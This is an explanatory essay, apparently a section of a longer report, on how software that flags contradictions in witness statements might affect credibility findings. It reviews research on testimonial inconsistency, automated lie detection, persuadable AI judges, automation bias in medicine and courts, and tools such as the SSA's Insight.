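A correct flag shows that two passages conflict, but not why. When both come from the same person, readers tend to suspect a lie or a bad memory. Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013), in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, report that inconsistency is the reason people most often give for disbelieving others. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility, cites a study in which the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions. That rule is useful only if honest people tell their story in much the same way each time.

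### Refugees interviewed twice

Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested this with 27 refugees from Kosovo and 16 from Bosnia. The United Kingdom had already let them stay under United Nations group programmes. None had told their story to win asylum, so they had no obvious reason to invent one.

The same psychologist interviewed each refugee twice through an interpreter, between 3 and 32 weeks apart. Each refugee described one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event, answered set questions about each, such as when it happened, and rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience. Four of the Bosnians left after the first interview.

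The researchers counted the details that differed at the second interview, including new ones, and divided that count by the number of details in the first. Every participant had some discrepancies. Individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65, and the average was 0.32, or about one discrepancy for every three original details. One man said at one interview that military police had "slapped around" his group and at the other that they had "badly beaten" them. Other refugees had lived through several similar events and may have mixed them up.

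People changed peripheral details more often than central ones. Among refugees with high levels of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies also increased with the delay between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), while the other refugees showed no such pattern. If officials treat discrepancies as signs of lying, a traumatised applicant's chances get worse the longer the authorities wait between interviews.

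This result about delay matters most for asylum policy, but it is one of the less secure. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted it. The Bosnians waited an average of 159 days between interviews and the Kosovans 29, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the effect. The study also did not establish that traumatic memories are less stable than ordinary ones.

No known liars took part, so the experiment can't show whether liars contradict themselves more often than honest people. It does show how little the mere existence of a discrepancy proves. By Bayes' rule, a discrepancy changes the odds that someone is lying as follows:

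$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{discrepancy} \mid \text{lying})}{P(\text{discrepancy} \mid \text{honest})}$$

All the refugees had discrepancies, so the probability that a truthful person's account contains one is close to 1. The probability for a liar cannot exceed 1, so finding a discrepancy can hardly raise the odds that someone is lying. A large number of discrepancies might be more informative, but nobody can tell without a comparison group of liars.

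Soldiers' accounts also change over time. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS) describes a 1997 study in which 59 Gulf War veterans completed a checklist of 19 experiences one month and two years after their return. Fifty-two changed at least one answer, most often about whether they had faced extreme threat to their personal safety. On that item, as many switched from yes to no as from no to yes, whereas exaggeration over time would have produced mostly changes to yes.

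### Dates, late disclosure and interpreters

A timeline check would flag some honest discrepancies. In *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, clinicians who had assessed applicants reported that many struggled to remember when events happened. A 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo described her experiences as if they had taken place within a few months, although her affidavit spread them over several years. These people were seeking asylum, so the study can't rule out invention as firmly as Herlihy and colleagues could. But it gives an adjudicator a reason to ask about memory before inferring anything from impossible dates.

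Omissions can have a similar cause. *Refugee blues* describes research by Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin in which survivors of sexual violence found it harder to disclose personal information in Home Office interviews. If a survivor first mentions a rape in a later statement, software could correctly flag that it is missing from the interview record, and the most serious event in the claim would then look like a late addition.

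There is much less evidence about interpreting. Herlihy and colleagues used an interpreter in every interview and did not measure how many discrepancies came from the translation. UNHCR's auditors found interpreting problems in half of the asylum interviews they observed, so translation could account for a substantial share of discrepancies. Doing without an interpreter also has risks. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, cite research suggesting that people speaking a second language may give simpler, less detailed accounts, which can resemble lies even when true.

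### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Herlihy and colleagues did not know what had really happened to the refugees. Other researchers solve this problem by showing people a film and then questioning them about it.

*Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) reports an experiment in which potential jurors considered contradicting an earlier statement the strongest sign that a witness is wrong. In a second experiment, witnesses watched a film of a robbery and gave two interviews two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in their overall accuracy, although contradictions and general agreement between interviews predicted it better together than separately. Accuracy on one subject did not predict accuracy on others. A witness who changes his mind about the robber's jacket may therefore still be right about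 what the robber said.

*Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, a study of repeated interviews, similarly concludes from earlier research that the belief that inconsistent witnesses are unreliable is misleading, because accuracy and consistency are not strongly related.

A new detail is logically different from a changed one. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* gives the example of a witness who first describes a man as brown-haired, and weeks later says he was blond and wore a black cardigan. At least one of the hair colours is probably wrong, but the cardigan doesn't conflict with the first description. Software should distinguish the two and, if it flags the cardigan at all, label it as an addition.

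CREST's *When does inconsistency matter?*, a guide for interviewers, gives similar advice. It draws on Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell's *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (2009) and warns that only certain types of inconsistency indicate that a memory error is more likely.

Some experimental evidence supports lawyers who distrust inconsistent witnesses. In *That's not what you said the first time*, people tried several times to recall a list of items. The items they recalled inconsistently were less accurate, and it made no difference whether they left an item out after the first attempt or recalled it only later. People with many inconsistencies were also less accurate about the items they recalled every time. The researchers concluded that many inconsistencies are a reason to give less weight to a witness's entire account.

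Remembering a list is very different from remembering a robbery, and the robbery experiment found only a weak link of this kind. Consistency is still of some use to adjudicators, because numerous contradictions are some evidence of a poor memory for the events. None of these experiments on accuracy tested whether contradictions are evidence of dishonesty.

### The case for letting software judge honesty

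Adjudicators sometimes have to decide whether a witness is honest, and people are bad at it. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Experience did not help, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

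In *Lie detection from multiple cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) combined 144 samples and found that several cues together could predict deception with about 68% accuracy. A program can weigh many cues at once, which people apparently do badly. It also doesn't get tired, and researchers can measure its errors on thousands of statements. If it makes fewer mistakes than a judge, refusing to use it means accepting more wrong decisions.

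The best evidence for this view comes from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 years of research on software for detecting lies in written or transcribed words. Across 3,653 models, average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. They conclude that such software is more accurate than unaided human judgment and as accurate as trained people who code statements by hand, and that it can process far more statements.

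### What happens when most people are honest

Experiments usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined Bond and DePaulo's data partly because of this artificial balance. In a court or tribunal, the share of liars is unknown and could be much lower.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 witnesses are lying, that each method keeps its error rates from the experiments, and that the trained software is equally accurate on lies and truths. The row for language models uses results from Markowitz and Levine, whose experiment is described next.

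| Method | Liars identified, of 100 | Honest witnesses called liars, of 900 | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without aids | 47 | 351 | 12% |
| General language models | 46 | 334 | 12% |
| Trained software, on average | 74 | 230 | 24% |

The trained software does better than people on both counts, but about three in four of the witnesses it labels as liars are honest. Loconte and colleagues found that models performed poorly when the numbers of true and false statements were unequal. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would achieve by always giving the more common answer.

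*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements from five datasets, among them court transcripts and interviews with students who denied cheating. Over 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time. Combined with how often they answered "truthful", this implies that they recognised about 46% of the lies and 63% of the truths, which is almost exactly the human pattern.

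Markowitz and Levine also gave the models published work on one of seven theories of deception. This did not improve average accuracy, but the choice of theory changed how suspicious the models were. They called 88.1% of the statements truthful with one theory and only 32.2% with another. With the first theory, the models would nearly always believe an honest asylum seeker, and with the second they usually would not, although they could hardly tell liars from honest people with either.

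### Whether the training carries over to witnesses

The 74.4% average also depends heavily on the data used to train the software. Loconte and colleagues report that 41.5% of the studies used fake reviews, for example of hotels, and that 82% used English. Researchers had clear, verifiable knowledge of which statements were lies in only 12.5% of the studies. In the most widely reused datasets, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by recognising a review's source.

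Court transcripts seem more relevant, and Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study in which a language model classified statements from them as honest or deceptive with nearly 80% accuracy. But the labels in that dataset rest on the evidence and verdicts in the cases. If a court wrongly disbelieved someone, the dataset labels an honest statement as a lie. A program trained to match the labels would learn to repeat the court's mistake, and doing so would raise its accuracy score.

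Performance also falls in new settings. Only about a quarter of the models in the review were tested on data from a separate source, and their accuracy on it was up to 4.7 percentage points lower. Some earlier studies found that accuracy fell to chance, for instance when software trained on lies about opinions was tested on lies about intentions.

Velutharambath and colleagues built a stricter test in which people wrote arguments for a claim and separately reported whether they believed it. An argument could therefore be factually correct and still dishonest. Models that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on this one. The language models tended to treat factual correctness as a sign of honesty. In a legal case, this tendency would count against an honest witness who got a date wrong and help a liar whose facts were mostly true.

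Most liars tell a good deal of truth. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested software on true accounts with lies embedded in them, and the best model reached 64% accuracy. An existing deception model that had not been retrained on these statements reached 56%. The warehouse supervisor's statement is also a true account with an embedded lie if he is lying only about when he left.

Newer language models may do better than any of these. Showing this would require testimony from realistic settings that is independently known to be true or false, which the field mostly lacks.

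The comparison with people is also less favourable to software than it first appears. Bond and DePaulo's participants had to judge statements without aids. As Markowitz and Levine point out, the two best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, and such tests exclude both. An adjudicator can compare the supervisor's statement with the gate log and ask him about it. Nobody knows how accurate adjudicators are, but with a full file they can probably do better than 54%. Software that finds the gate log helps them check statements against evidence, which is more reliable than judging the statements alone.

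### AI judges and the quality of argument

A program that decided whom to believe would also read the parties' arguments on that question. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Suttle and Lillis, of Maynooth University and University College Dublin, tested how far AI judges respond to good advocacy. They used 15 appeals that had divided real judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge.

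Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, from two different advocates. The researchers assigned the sides at random. The stronger advocates won 58–71% of cases on average, depending on the judge, whereas each advocate would have won about half if the quality of the arguments made no difference. When the strongest faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

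The order of the arguments also mattered. In a smaller test, swapping which side came first changed between 11% and 58% of the decisions. The 58% was for GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. It had looked like one of the judges least open to persuasion, but it was probably just bad at telling a strong argument from a weak one.

Some persuasion is desirable, because otherwise there would be "no point in letting the parties argue their case", as Suttle told Scottish Legal News in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026). The cases were also hard, with either result defensible, and the researchers did not test human judges, who may be just as easy to sway. Changing a decision because the arguments came in a different order is harder to defend.

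This experiment kept the facts fixed, so it did not test whether a lawyer could persuade an AI judge to disbelieve a witness. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this. Its simulated jurors read emotional statements by defendants and tended to keep their early impressions. Neither study shows how software would handle a full hearing, but together they give reason to expect that a party with a skilled lawyer would have an advantage if an AI made credibility findings. Advocacy is less likely to affect a flag that only quotes two passages, because the reader can check whether they conflict.

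### One product that labels lies and one that checks documents

Lawyers can already buy both kinds of software. Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025) describes TruthOrLie, which analyses a speaker's tone, facial expressions and speech patterns. In a demonstration, the app processes a 2007 interview in which the baseball player Alex Rodriguez denies using performance-enhancing drugs, and it displays four red bars with the word "lie". Rodriguez later admitted using steroids.

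The company's founder, Michael Breyer, developed it from videos of people known to have lied. He said its accuracy in internal tests was "constantly over 70%". If it correctly classified 70% of liars and 70% of honest speakers, and one speaker in ten were lying, only about one in five of the speakers it flagged would be lying. A demonstration that includes only famous liars can't show how often it wrongly flags honest speakers.

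Breyer suggests using the label to choose follow-up questions in a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. If a witness denies being close to a board member and the bars light up, the lawyer might ask whether the two have ever had lunch together. This use is fairly harmless because the answer can be checked and the lawyer can forget the label. An adjudicator who saw the same four bars would find them harder to forget, and the witness would have no specific claim to rebut.

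The London company Wexler sells a tool that compares deposition testimony with documents the lawyer has uploaded and flags possible contradictions. Its founder, Gregory Mostyn, said it was not the company's place to determine whether something is a lie. "You check the source, and you decide what to do," he told Bloomberg Government. Such a flag is much closer to what an adjudicator would need, because anyone can open the document and see whether the passages conflict.

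Mostyn prefers to call this "fact checking", a slightly risky name because it suggests that the documents are correct and only the witness needs checking. In the warehouse case, the wrong date could be the one in the medical report. The article also gives no figures for how many contradictions Wexler's tool misses or wrongly flags.

### What a flag can be evidence of

If the warehouse worker and her doctor are describing the same fall, the flag about its date is good evidence that one of the two documents is wrong, but it does not show which one. If the date in the medical report came from her, the flag is also weak evidence that she is unreliable about dates. It gives the adjudicator little help in deciding whether she spoke to her supervisor, and almost none in deciding whether she is honest.

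Counting flags is a poor way to compare two witnesses, even if every flag is correct. Someone who gives one statement can't contradict an earlier one. Someone who gives four has

$$\frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6$$

pairs of statements that could conflict. Asylum seekers and child witnesses often have to tell their story several times, so they will tend to collect more flags than a witness on the other side who signed a single page.

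A contradiction can still help prove a lie when other evidence explains it. Suppose camera footage shows the supervisor talking to the worker at 14:15, and an email shows that the supervisor watched the footage before signing his statement that he left at 13:30. The adjudicator could then reasonably find that the supervisor lied. The flag about the gate log would have given someone a reason to look for the footage, but the finding would rest on what the supervisor knew when he signed.

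## Experiments on how machine advice changes human decisions

An accurate flag can still lead to a bad credibility finding if the adjudicator gives it too much weight. Some laws require human oversight of AI, but a person with the final say can still approve whatever the software suggests. The public may not object to this. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but overall this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely scrutinised it.

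Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it flags nothing, without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both forms in aviation and monitoring work, where people act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

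Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which adjudicators received contradiction flags and then decided whom to believe. The available evidence comes from studies of judges with risk scores, officials with chatbots, law students with checklists and doctors with marked-up scans.

### Judges and officials who received advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the judge received a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The assessment contained three scores based mostly on criminal history and a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but still went against it in roughly 30% of cases. If the judge would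 otherwise have disagreed in about a third of cases, the advice changed about one in six of those decisions. The judge's error rate stayed the same.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, finds little sign that judges rely on the scores too much. Judges often override them, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time. But most of this research concerns a few American tools that predict what a defendant will do next. A judge may find it easier to reject a prediction than to forget a contradiction in a witness's own words.

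Advice had a much larger effect in an experiment with benefits caseworkers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, and 94 of the caseworkers also saw chatbot suggestions. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct, depending on the participant. Caseworkers without suggestions scored 49% on average, and those with the most accurate chatbots scored 76%.

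The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions on 35 questions on which caseworkers scored 38% unaided. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers could hardly tell good chatbots from bad ones, and the suggestions reduced the median time per question only from 38 seconds to 37.

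These results allow a rough estimate of how accurate advice must be before it helps. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points, from 75% to 85%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 50. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct, the advice helps on average only when

$$10p > 50(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > 83\%$$

Only four of the questions were easy, so the threshold is approximate, but advice has to be very good to help people with a task they already do well. People are often good at deciding whether two short passages conflict, but not at finding those passages among thousands of pages.

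The largest experiment with judges measured how many cases they resolved. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with tailored training, JudgeGPT with general training, or general training alone. In a district with a typical share of judges given JudgeGPT and tailored training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but a low appeal rate is weak evidence that judges believed the right witnesses, because appeal courts rarely disturb credibility findings.

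### A test with real debt files

The experiment closest to AI flagging problems in a case file concerns debt claims that nobody defends. A court can then enter a default judgment for the creditor, but it must first check that the papers meet certain legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted such a judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

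Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 of these files each, with up to ten minutes per file. Some students, chosen at random, received an assistant that labelled each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked to quotations from the file. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

| Requirement | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with it | Time saved |
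|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Request for judgment consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

The last requirement is a contradiction check, because the creditor may not request more than it claimed in its complaint. Going by the published rates, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defects, compared with 11 of 18 without it, but wrongly rejected about 18 sound requests instead of 13, so accuracy barely changed. The defects came from very few files, so the improvement in catching defects may not be reliable.

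Students using the assistant sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. Court staff might catch fewer, since they have about four minutes per file. The students also did not have to judge anyone's honesty. The assistant answered every question, and an answer of "satisfied" is probably more reassuring than the absence of a flag.

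### When a flag receives too much weight

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that might contain a tumour. It leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, so it is closer than a risk score to a tool that flags contradictions in a case. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read mammograms with and without such marks. With the marks, they identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32.2%. They also called back healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. This was 58 more correct detections and 118 more false alarms.

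Marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software make readers of medical images more suspicious of the places marked, according to research reported by Barnes (2008) for a radiology news site. Readers who were better at the task without software were less likely to change their answers because of a wrong mark. One radiologist in the audience objected that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for". The objection is fair, since a mark that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, but a flag can raise more suspicion than the conflict deserves. In the warehouse case, a prominent flag about the date of the fall might also make the worker's account of the conversation seem doubtful.

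People may find mistaken criticism particularly hard to correct when it comes from a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to mark student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as AI's than if it was labelled as a person's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Flags in legal cases are not scores, but they are often critical too, because they cast doubt on somebody's account.

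Too many flags can cause the opposite problem. In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012), radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts, although the software helped them reduce errors.

### When a missing flag reassures

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports what happens when detection software misses a cancer. The researchers gave 20 experienced readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. In 20 of those 30, the software had either marked nothing or marked only the wrong places. The readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and the researchers chose the cases so that the change would not be obvious.

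The readers detected only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software. This group detected significantly more, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Some of the difference could therefore come from the readers themselves. But the group with the software included 12 radiologists and the other group only 6, so a lack of qualifications does not obviously explain the difference.

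The same effect could cancel out the benefit of flags in a case file. If the software flags a share *s* of the important contradictions, and the adjudicator accepts those flags and finds a share *u* of the rest, the total share found is

$$s + (1-s)u$$

Suppose an adjudicator working alone would find 60% of the contradictions in a case, and the software flags 55%, about the share that *CLASH* found between documents in one collection. If the adjudicator searches as carefully as before and the remaining contradictions are no harder to find, the total found is 82%. If the adjudicator searches less because of the flags and finds only 10% of the contradictions the software missed, the total is 59.5%, slightly worse than with no software. At most rates between 10% and 60%, the total is higher than without software, but the adjudicator is more likely to miss the contradictions that weren't flagged.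 A party whose case depends on one of those is worse off.

More recent research is mixed. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested software that displays a message beside the mammogram instead of marking the image. How certain the message sounded affected how well people detected cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, doctors gave a second opinion after either an AI or a human had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion, so the doctors evidently did not defer to the AI by default. But they also dismissed a few cancers it had found, and final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%).

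### First suggestions and anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or suggestion on a later judgement. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, asked experienced legal professionals to choose a prison sentence after considering a demand for a particular term. The demand affected their sentences even when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, or when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

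*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a similar experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months chose sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one for 12 months. That gap was more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands. Anchoring is also a practical concern for AI tools, and prosecutors in Shanghai have reported it.

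Software can easily attach a number to a flag, such as a confidence score or a count of contradictions for each witness, even though the flag does not propose a criminal sentence. Telling adjudicators to disregard that number may not be enough, since even numbers rolled on dice influence legal professionals.

A suggested answer can also strongly affect experts outside the law. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and were shown ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of marks on brain scans, including false marks where there was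 no aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable: no mark | Brain scans called unremarkable: false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The most experienced readers resisted the false marks completely but not the wrong ratings. This fits the idea that people find it easier to reject a mark they can inspect than a proposed answer. The evidence is weak, because the tasks differed and only nine people read the brain scans.

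### Tests of possible remedies

Little direct evidence supports the obvious precaution of having adjudicators form their own view before they see any flags. In the mammogram experiment, readers were told to examine the films before looking at the software's output, and they still did worse than the group without the software. But they did not have to record a decision first, so the experiment does not show whether requiring one would work.

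Software can also withhold its findings until someone asks for them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a Dutch system that hides its marks until the reader queries a spot. This avoids distracting the reader with false marks, but the software cannot point out a spot the reader never considered. An adjudicator using such a system would have to suspect a problem with the supervisor's departure time before asking about it.

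The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some saw the advice automatically, some had to click for it, some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect, and some had none. AI could reduce biases such as anchoring, but the effect depended on how the advice was presented and on the type of bias.

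Deciding first may also commit judges to their initial impressions. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2024) describe a Shenzhen court where the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. They argue that this could reinforce what the judge already believed, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence. In the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom*, Liu warned that with such a convenient tool "you may be less likely to write and think thoroughly". A duty to give reasons is therefore a weaker safeguard if software drafts the reasons. None of these experiments measured how much the duty reduces automation bias.

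The evidence for showing people the source is somewhat better. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, while explanations they could check against evidence reduced that reliance. Their own study cannot confirm this, because every student with the assistant also had the quotations. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Flagging a contradiction is similar to highlighting, except that a flag also marks the two passages as conflicting.

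Warnings about errors look less promising. According to Gosciak and colleagues, evidence that they work is limited, and they can make people distrust accurate suggestions too. Such distrust can lead to wrong answers. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, when following every suggestion would have given them 100%. A warning also needs to cover the right kind of error. Before the earlier mammogram trial, the researchers had shown readers examples of inappropriate marks, which would not necessarily prepare them for cancers with no mark.

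Teaching users what a tool does well may help more than a general warning. In Pakistan, tailored training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to catch. It also led them to use the tool about four times as much, so the training did not work by discouraging use.

### How far the results apply to flags

An adjudicator can often check a contradiction flag in under a minute by reading both passages. A judge cannot check a risk score that way, and a doctor may need a biopsy to check a mark on a mammogram. False contradiction flags should therefore mislead people less often than wrong recommendations, if the adjudicator opens the documents.

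When the software overlooks a contradiction, the adjudicator has no flag to open. The mammogram results are therefore more worrying for overlooked contradictions than for wrongly flagged ones. False flags for missing evidence fall somewhere in between, because it is harder to confirm that evidence is missing than that two statements conflict.

Checking a correct flag only confirms the mismatch. None of these experiments shows whether adjudicators then doubt the rest of an honest witness's evidence more than they should.

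### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would need cases in which the researchers know who is telling the truth. They could stage a workplace accident, collect statements from the people involved and ask some of them to lie. Each case file would include an important contradiction that the software does not flag and a correct flag about a trivial mistake by an honest witness. Some files would also contain a false flag. Real judges, tribunal members or asylum officers would then decide the cases in one of four groups:

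- The file alone.
- The file with flags from the start.
- The file alone until they record a provisional view, then the flags.
- The file alone until they record a provisional view, then the same extra time with the file but no flags.

The last group would show whether any benefit of the flags came just from taking a second look. The researchers would measure how many unflagged contradictions each group found, how much they believed the honest witness, whether their findings of fact were correct and how long they took. The researchers should also record whether adjudicators opened the quoted documents and what they asked the witnesses.

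Each adjudicator should stay in one group, because someone who has seen flags on one file may read the next file differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how an experiment's design can change how readily judges follow advice.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that adjudicators find 50% of the unflagged contradictions without flags and 40% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

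$$\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55}{0.10^2} \approx 388$$

file readings. The same person's readings tend to resemble each other, and with 12 files each and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the requirement rises to about 600. That is 50 adjudicators per group, or 200 in all. At an hour per file, they would spend 2,400 hours on it.

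## Tools in use in the United States, China and Britain

Public bodies already use software to check or summarise case material. Insight, a program at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), checks judges' written decisions for mistakes. Shanghai's 206 system checks the evidence in criminal cases and also recommends sentences. A tool at the British Home Office summarises asylum interviews. It does not flag problems, but its summaries can leave out part of an applicant's account before anyone compares that account with the rest of the file.

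### Insight and the judge's own reasoning

If the Social Security Administration (SSA) refuses someone disability benefits, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If she loses there, she can ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the decision, and the council may send the case back to a judge (remand it). At the hearing level, the judge typically gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision for the judge to review. On appeal, analysts read the finished decision and recommend what the council should do.

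Decision writers run Insight on drafts, and appeal analysts run it on issued decisions. The program extracts the findings and reasons from the text, adds data such as the claimant's date of birth from the agency's records, and checks for roughly 30 quality issues (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, 2022). Most of these are internal inconsistencies or departures from agency policy. A decision would contradict itself, for example, if it found that a man could stand for only two hours a day but could work as a patrolling security guard. One check tests whether an age-related regulation cited in the decision applies at the claimant's age.

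Insight produces an alert with links to the relevant policies. It does not decide any part of the case or recommend how to fix the problem, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat its alerts as a starting point for their own analysis.

Disability decisions are unusually easy for software to read. The law sets out five questions in a fixed order, such as whether the claimant is still working and whether her condition is severe, and staff write their answers into templates that follow that order. Insight can therefore look for each finding in roughly the expected place. Witness statements have no such structure, so good results on disability decisions would not necessarily carry over to testimony.

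Insight also does not search the medical records or testimony in the claimant's file. Suppose the judge in the warehouse case wrote that the supervisor left at 13:30 and, ten paragraphs later, that the worker told him about her fall in person at 14:15. Software like Insight could flag the contradiction. If the judge accepted 13:30 throughout and never mentioned the gate log, the decision would be internally consistent, so the software would have nothing to flag.

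### What the audit of Insight found

Most of the public figures on Insight come from a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It describes the appeals office's study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the program. Use was voluntary, and analysts chose it 55–60% of the time.

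Analysts who used Insight recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. The adjudicators above them returned 12.6% of the users' cases for further work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the non-users' cases. The users also finished cases an average of 4.7 days sooner.

The analysts chose whether to use Insight, so the more careful ones may have used it more often. The cases may also have differed, since Insight did not then handle dismissals or decisions that were only partly favourable to the claimant. A higher error count could include false flags that analysts accepted. The lower return rate is some evidence against this, but the adjudicators used Insight themselves about a quarter of the time and may have been readier to approve an analysis that matched the flags on their own screens.

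A second study by the appeals office found that precision was above 86% for two of the flags. This is much better than the 66% that the best *LegalWiz* detector achieved between documents, although Insight's task is easier. The figure covers only two of about 30 flags and does not measure recall. One user told the auditors about a decision in which he had found a few legal errors and Insight had flagged none.

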